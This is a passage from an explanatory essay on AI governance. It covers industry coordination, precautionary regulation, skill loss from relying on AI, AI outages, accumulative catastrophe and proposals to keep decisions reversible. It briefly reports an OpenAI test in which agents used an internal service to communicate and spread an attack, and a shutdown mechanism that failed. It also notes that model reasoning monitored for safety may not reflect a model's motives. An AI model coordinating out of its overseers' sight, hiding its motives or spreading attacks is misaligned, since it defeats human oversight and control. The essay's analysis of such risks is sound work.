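Redirecting the whole industry is even harder. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, but that agreement might be difficult. Anthropic had argued in August that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies were still developing new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. Bariach and Law compare this kind of problem to a fishing fleet in which 90 boats turn back to protect whales, ten go on to make a catch, and fewer captains may turn back the next time.

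OpenAI could stop its own agents because it controlled all of them, much as the Chicago exchange controlled every trade in its contracts. Only a government has that kind of control over rival AI companies or all the petrol stations in a country, and it usually needs a law before it can act. Elections and public campaigns can produce such laws, but rarely in time to stop a fast failure.

### Acting early on poor information

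Kolt and colleagues propose three principles for governments that face this problem. The first is to act early and on a large enough scale. Human reviewers cannot keep up with a trading tool that thousands of firms use, so regulators may need automated oversight despite its own risks. The second is to keep adapting the rules as new information arrives. Regulators have to seek out that information, for example by making companies keep records and report incidents. The history of circuit breakers since 2010 fits this second principle well.

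The third principle concerns how much evidence of risk a regulator should need before acting. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a regulator might tighten safety rules after interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results. By that standard, the on-call staff at OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June, when they knew agents were using an internal service to communicate but did not know what would follow.

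Critics reply that such precaution sacrifices the benefits of new technology to avoid uncertain harms. Kolt and colleagues answer that the harms from delay can multiply, while the burdens of acting early often only add up. Suppose a fault in an AI system would cost £1 million in its first week and double each week after, and that extra checks costing £1 million a week would prevent it. Over ten weeks, the fault would cost £1,023 million and the checks £10 million, so the checks are worth having if there is more than about a 1% chance that the fault is real. If the fault cost a steady £1 million a week, the checks would break even only if the fault were certain. The argument therefore depends on whether the harm grows this way, which Kolt and colleagues say future work must examine case by case.

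A harder objection is that early rules can lock in the mistakes of the people who wrote them. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know what to change, and that by the time they know, changing it has become expensive. Early rules can become difficult to change in the same way, because companies build their products and procedures around them.

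The European Union's AI Act shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Soon after the Act became law in 2024, companies found that models could gain new abilities by using more computing power when answering questions, which the threshold does not measure. A law requiring companies to monitor their models' written reasoning, as OpenAI now does, could have a similar weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web.

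Adaptable rules are a partial answer. The European Commission can change the AI Act's figure without a new law, and China dropped its circuit breaker within days because hardly anyone had come to depend on it. But adaptable rules are also easy to remove. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety required companies to report on their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

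The £1 million checks involve the same trade-off. If the fault did not exist but nobody removed the checks for 20 years, they would cost £1,040 million, slightly more than the disaster they were meant to prevent. Making them expire after ten weeks unless a regulator renews them would limit the expense. But companies that profit from a slow drift could then end the checks just by blocking a renewal, and they would know the deadline in advance.

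## Does dependence on AI make harm irreversible?

OpenAI could shut down its July test because no customer needed the agents' work. A city that had run its lending, hiring and permits through AI for twenty years could also switch its agents off, but loans, recruitment and building work might stop with them. If a society depends on a harmful system too much to switch it off, a mistake that it could once have corrected may become permanent.

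### From use to dependence

Dependence can build up through steps that each look sensible at the time. Suppose a city's permit office hands routine applications to an AI agent. The staff then get less practice and the office hires fewer juniors, so older officials lose skills that younger ones never learn. Because hardly anyone uses the manual procedure, the office scraps the paper forms and ends its contract with outside surveyors.

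Meanwhile, other people reorganise their work around the agent. Builders who get an answer within an hour stop allowing time for delays, and banks release construction loans automatically when a permit arrives. The city also writes more detailed building rules, because the agent can check them at no extra cost. The mayor still has the legal power to switch the agent off, but doing so would halt building sites across the city. Even an office that had kept all its staff would depend on the agent if the staff could no longer handle the number and complexity of the applications.

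According to *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, managers overlook the early steps because AI output looks like the work of skilled people. They conclude that they no longer need the skill and hire fewer people, then discover the loss only when something breaks that an experienced worker could have diagnosed. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. The essay cites a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had sped them up. AI has improved a lot since then, so the tools may no longer slow programmers down, but people could easily still misjudge their effect. The essay draws on other people's research and does not measure how often the whole sequence occurs.

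Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, they can treat many of those complications without opening the abdomen. *Who's in Charge?* points out that sailors who replace star navigation with GPS lose a skill without losing control of their lives. A lost skill matters more if nothing else can do the job when the AI fails, or if people need the skill to judge the AI's work.

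### An illustration: seven years to the threshold

Suppose the permit office could process all its applications by hand when it adopted the agent, and it needs half of that capacity to keep essential building work going. If the capacity shrinks by 10% a year from disuse, 90% remains after one year and 81% after two. About 48% (0.9^7) remains after seven years, so the office falls below the half it needs during the seventh year. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such a rate for a whole institution.

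The office could also hold a yearly drill in which staff work without the agent. In the table, each drill restores a fixed share of the capacity the office has lost so far.

| Capacity lost each year | No drills | Drill restores a tenth of the loss | Drill restores a fifth of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14th year | Never | Never |
| 10% | 7th year | 15th year | Never |
| 20% | 4th year | 4th year | 6th year |

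A weak drill can therefore seem to work for years before it fails. If capacity falls by 10% a year and each drill restores a tenth of the lost capacity, capacity stays above the threshold of one half for 14 years but drops below it in the 15th. To keep capacity above the threshold indefinitely, each drill would have to restore at least a ninth of the lost capacity, or at least a quarter if capacity fell by 20% a year.

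The agent keeps issuing permits after the office crosses the threshold, so the office discovers that it has no working fallback only when it needs one. The office would also learn from a drill how much capacity it had left, which may be as useful as the practice.

Crossing the threshold doesn't make the loss permanent either. After 20 years without drills, the office would have 12% of its original capacity. If its remaining experts could train enough people to double that capacity every year, it would be back above half in just over two years. The harm would be lasting only if the city couldn't manage until then. A city can survive that long without new building permits, but not without food or clean water.

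### Do people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

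The study was not randomised, and it covered only a few months in one country. The doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the two periods. The review found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after using it.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

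| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the AI's removal differed significantly from those at the start. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' result could have fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%, so the two studies may not contradict each other. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another study of AI-assisted examinations, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal.

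People who start out using AI for a task may never learn to do it themselves. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which Anthropic's researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly at diagnosing errors, which a person supervising an AI programmer would have to do. The trial covered a single task, so it can't show how much the engineers would have learned over a year.

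The closest evidence to the permit office is a 2018 study, which Lenharo also reports, of a group of accountants who had used automated software for more than a decade. The software did not use AI. When the accountants lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Do people hand over their judgement?

People could also come to depend on AI to form their beliefs and make their personal decisions. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

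One study of conversations with Claude mostly measured the potential for harm, since the researchers could rarely see what users did next. In some conversations, users asked Claude for romantic messages dozens of times and seemed to send them almost unchanged. A few later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people who submit ratings may have changed over that time. Users rated these potentially harmful conversations more favourably than average.

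A rate of one in a thousand is low for any one user, but if people held 100 million such conversations a day, 100,000 of them could be severe. Even so, many separate harms are not the same as a society losing its ability to govern itself. None of these studies, including the research on doctors, tests whether a society has become dependent. To show that, researchers would need evidence that most people in an essential occupation had lost the same skill, that nobody could replace them, and that they could not relearn it before serious damage occurred.

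### When the AI stops working

Outages come closer to a test, because many users lose the same service at once. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some users, though nobody has confirmed a common cause. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but all three going down together is unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI fixed its first fault in about 34 minutes, but another followed. Anthropic's problem ended the same morning, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

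Such failures seem to have become more frequent. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by the company Ookla of user complaints about four AI services in the United States. Ookla counted a day as a major disruption for a service if complaints exceeded ten times that service's typical number. It found 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Some of the increase may come from user growth, since more users send more complaints about the same fault.

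Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, measured how quickly users recover from AI outages. Wu compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared it with public records of automated trading on Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can run trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer traders than usual released a new program. The number was again about a third below normal two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading as before.

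The traders had evidently come to rely on AI to write code, but an outage delayed their work by only a few days. Their running programs were unaffected because they do not use an AI model when they trade. A lending agent uses one to make its decisions, so an outage would stop those decisions immediately.

Results from other interruptions are similar. Wu cites research on customer-support workers who had used AI for several months and kept their faster pace when it failed, presumably because they had learned from it. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study of 36,000 programmers during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Experienced programmers were no less productive overall, though slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced ones did more and better work without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was only a few months old, so the programmers had had little time to forget how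 to work without it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), in which office workers kept diaries during four days without language models, did find gaps in how they worked. Tanner reports that the chief health information officer at Duke Health, an American hospital group, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

So far, losing AI for hours or days has caused inconvenience and delay. But people can get through a short outage by postponing work, which would not help if the AI were gone for a year. The outages also affected services that assist people, and few institutions have yet dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand.

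### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that failures people could survive one at a time might together cause permanent harm. She distinguishes two routes to human extinction or unrecoverable collapse. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, and the usual example is a superintelligent system that pursues a badly chosen goal and seizes the resources humans need. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until it cannot recover from one more shock. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate.

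Her sequence begins with a disturbance, such as a software fault or a cyberattack. The disturbance spreads through connections between systems, and feedback then amplifies it. Finally, society crosses a threshold beyond which it changes abruptly and cannot return.

Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which fake news has destroyed public trust, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments cannot organise a joint response because each is busy with its own crisis and citizens no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The blackout would have been a disaster in any year, but in this story the earlier damage prevents recovery.

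### The weakest link

Good evidence supports the early links in this chain. AI services fail regularly, and the agents in OpenAI's July test spread an attack that few of them would have carried out alone. In the 2010 flash crash, automated systems amplified a disturbance, though a five-second pause interrupted the process.

The weakest link is the last one, from a severe collapse to one that humanity never recovers from. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread worldwide, but not that it lasts, since most economies recovered within a few years. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that earlier research put the probability of an unrecoverable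 collapse extremely low. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that people live in scattered places and varied conditions, so some of them could probably adapt. It also argues that each link needs its own evidence, because proof that AI could cause a disaster does not show that the disaster would be permanent.

Dependence on AI could make society less likely to recover from a collapse. Suppose that a disturbance has a 50% chance of spreading, then a 50% chance of being amplified, and then a 50% chance of causing a collapse. If society fails to recover from 1% of collapses, the disturbance has a one in 800 chance of doing permanent harm. If dependence raises that share to 10%, the chance becomes one in 80, even though AI is no more likely to fail. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why the ability to recover deserves as much attention as preventing accidents.

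Dependence on AI may be more likely to cause a lasting loss of human influence than to cause an unrecoverable collapse. After a collapse, the AI systems would probably stop working too, so survivors would have strong reasons to relearn what they had forgotten, and they might still have books to learn from. In gradual disempowerment, the AI systems keep working, so nothing forces people to relearn anything, and taking back control gets harder every year.

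Even this loss need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that after handing over decisions, people may still have the right to reverse the arrangement, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can make the change. The loss becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way to reverse it. A parliament that kept the legal right to switch off its AI but had no replacement would have lost one of these three.

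### Does unpredictability make permanent harm more likely?

People who fear permanent harm can argue that an unpredictable society is more likely to cause it by accident. People can't know when to stop if they don't know where a threshold lies. The permit office crossed its threshold without anyone noticing, and a society with thousands of such offices could cross many at once. Several systems may also fail together unexpectedly, leaving people without a fallback when they need it. Even if a society has survived many unpredictable crises, a single further one could destroy it.

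The opposite argument is that an unpredictable society would not stay in a bad state either. The forces that upset good institutions would also upset a dictatorship or an economy run by AI for its own ends. Rivals would appear, software would fail and people would find weaknesses the rulers had overlooked. On this view, anyone who predicts permanent harm has to assume that society will become much more stable than it has ever been.

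Some invented numbers help separate the two arguments. Suppose a healthy society has a 2% chance each year of falling into a bad state, and a society in the bad state has a 10% chance each year of escaping. The society then stays in the bad state for ten years on average and spends about a sixth of its history there. If dependence cuts the yearly chance of escape to 1%, the average stay grows to a century and the society spends two-thirds of its history in the bad state. If escape is impossible, a healthy society has an 87% chance of being trapped within a hundred years.

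The optimistic argument is therefore right only about bad states that people can leave. It does not apply to extinction, and it is little comfort to people who would live through a century of bad government. It also assumes that unpredictable events will end the bad state. In the traffic game, daily traffic was chaotic but the long-run average stayed fixed. Similarly, a society's politics could be unpredictable while the same people or systems stayed in charge. For instance, if a ruler used AI to correct every departure from a chosen order, surprises would still occur but change little.

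However, the pessimistic argument is weaker than it seems, because unknown thresholds make a society more likely to lose its fallbacks by accident but no less able to rebuild them. Unpredictability is most dangerous when a single event can do permanent damage, and least dangerous when people have time to notice a problem and the means to act on it. Dependence on AI makes both situations worse by removing people's means to act.

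### What it costs to keep decisions reversible

An institution can preserve its skills by having staff regularly work without AI. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because reliance on autopilots can weaken their skills. But people may get worse service while staff practice. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found growths in about eight more patients per hundred when they used AI. If they did a tenth of their examinations without it, they would find growths in about eight fewer patients per thousand overall. A hospital would have to weigh those patients against others who might be harmed if the AI failed and no doctor could manage without it.

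Competition also discourages such practice, because a bank that pays spare loan officers has higher costs than its rivals. If a regulator required every bank to keep them, customers would pay slightly more for loans in ordinary years in return for protection in a rare bad one.

Written procedures are no substitute for a tested fallback. OpenAI's automatic shutdown, for example, failed when the company needed it in September. The permit office would have to switch its agent off for a day during a normal week, and deal with the delays, to learn whether it could manage without the agent. One such day a year would take up about 0.4% of the office's working time. But a one-day test would not show whether staff could cope for a month, and a month-long test might do much of the damage it was meant to prevent.

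Buying from several suppliers helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three AI services are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, all three are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a shared cause also takes them all down 0.1% of the time, that rises to almost nine hours a year. After the September outage, SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, apologised to "compute partners" affected by a fault at its data centre in Memphis, according to Xinhua. Companies that sell rival models may therefore depend on the same data centres. Using a second supplier also requires a second set of tests after every update, and probably means giving some work to a model that is not the best available. For a city's most essential services, at least one fallback should not use AI.

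A more ambitious proposal is to reserve irreversible acts for humans. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) proposes barring AI systems from making decisions that are very hard to reverse, such as using military force or shutting down a power grid, and from directly controlling critical resources such as weapons, energy and large sums of money. It also proposes requiring outside approval before a system can expand its own powers. The paper's reason is that rare errors add up. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing irreversible harm, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million independent decisions will cause it.

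Shu and Wei prove that humans keep ultimate control as long as these limits hold, without anyone having to prove that the AI is always right. But the result follows almost directly from its assumptions, since a system with no authority over irreversible acts, critical resources or its own growth has little power to take control. The hard part is making the limits last, and Shu and Wei expect organisations to weaken them because human review costs money and slows decisions.

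The staff time needed for human review depends heavily on which decisions count as irreversible. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and one in a thousand needs review, a single official can handle all ten and spend about 45 minutes on each. If one in twenty needs review, officials have to check 500 a day, which at ten minutes each takes more than 80 hours, or about ten full-time staff. With fewer staff, officials would probably start approving decisions without reading them. In a war or a cyberattack, even a ten-minute review could be too slow.

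Such a rule would also miss harm that builds up from decisions that are each easy to reverse. In the imaginary city, the lending agent could have restored credit to the declining district at any time, the hiring agents could have changed their rankings, and the permit office could have rehired a surveyor. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. These bodies would need to collect data that no single office has a reason to gather, such as how many loan officers across the city could still assess a loan without AI.
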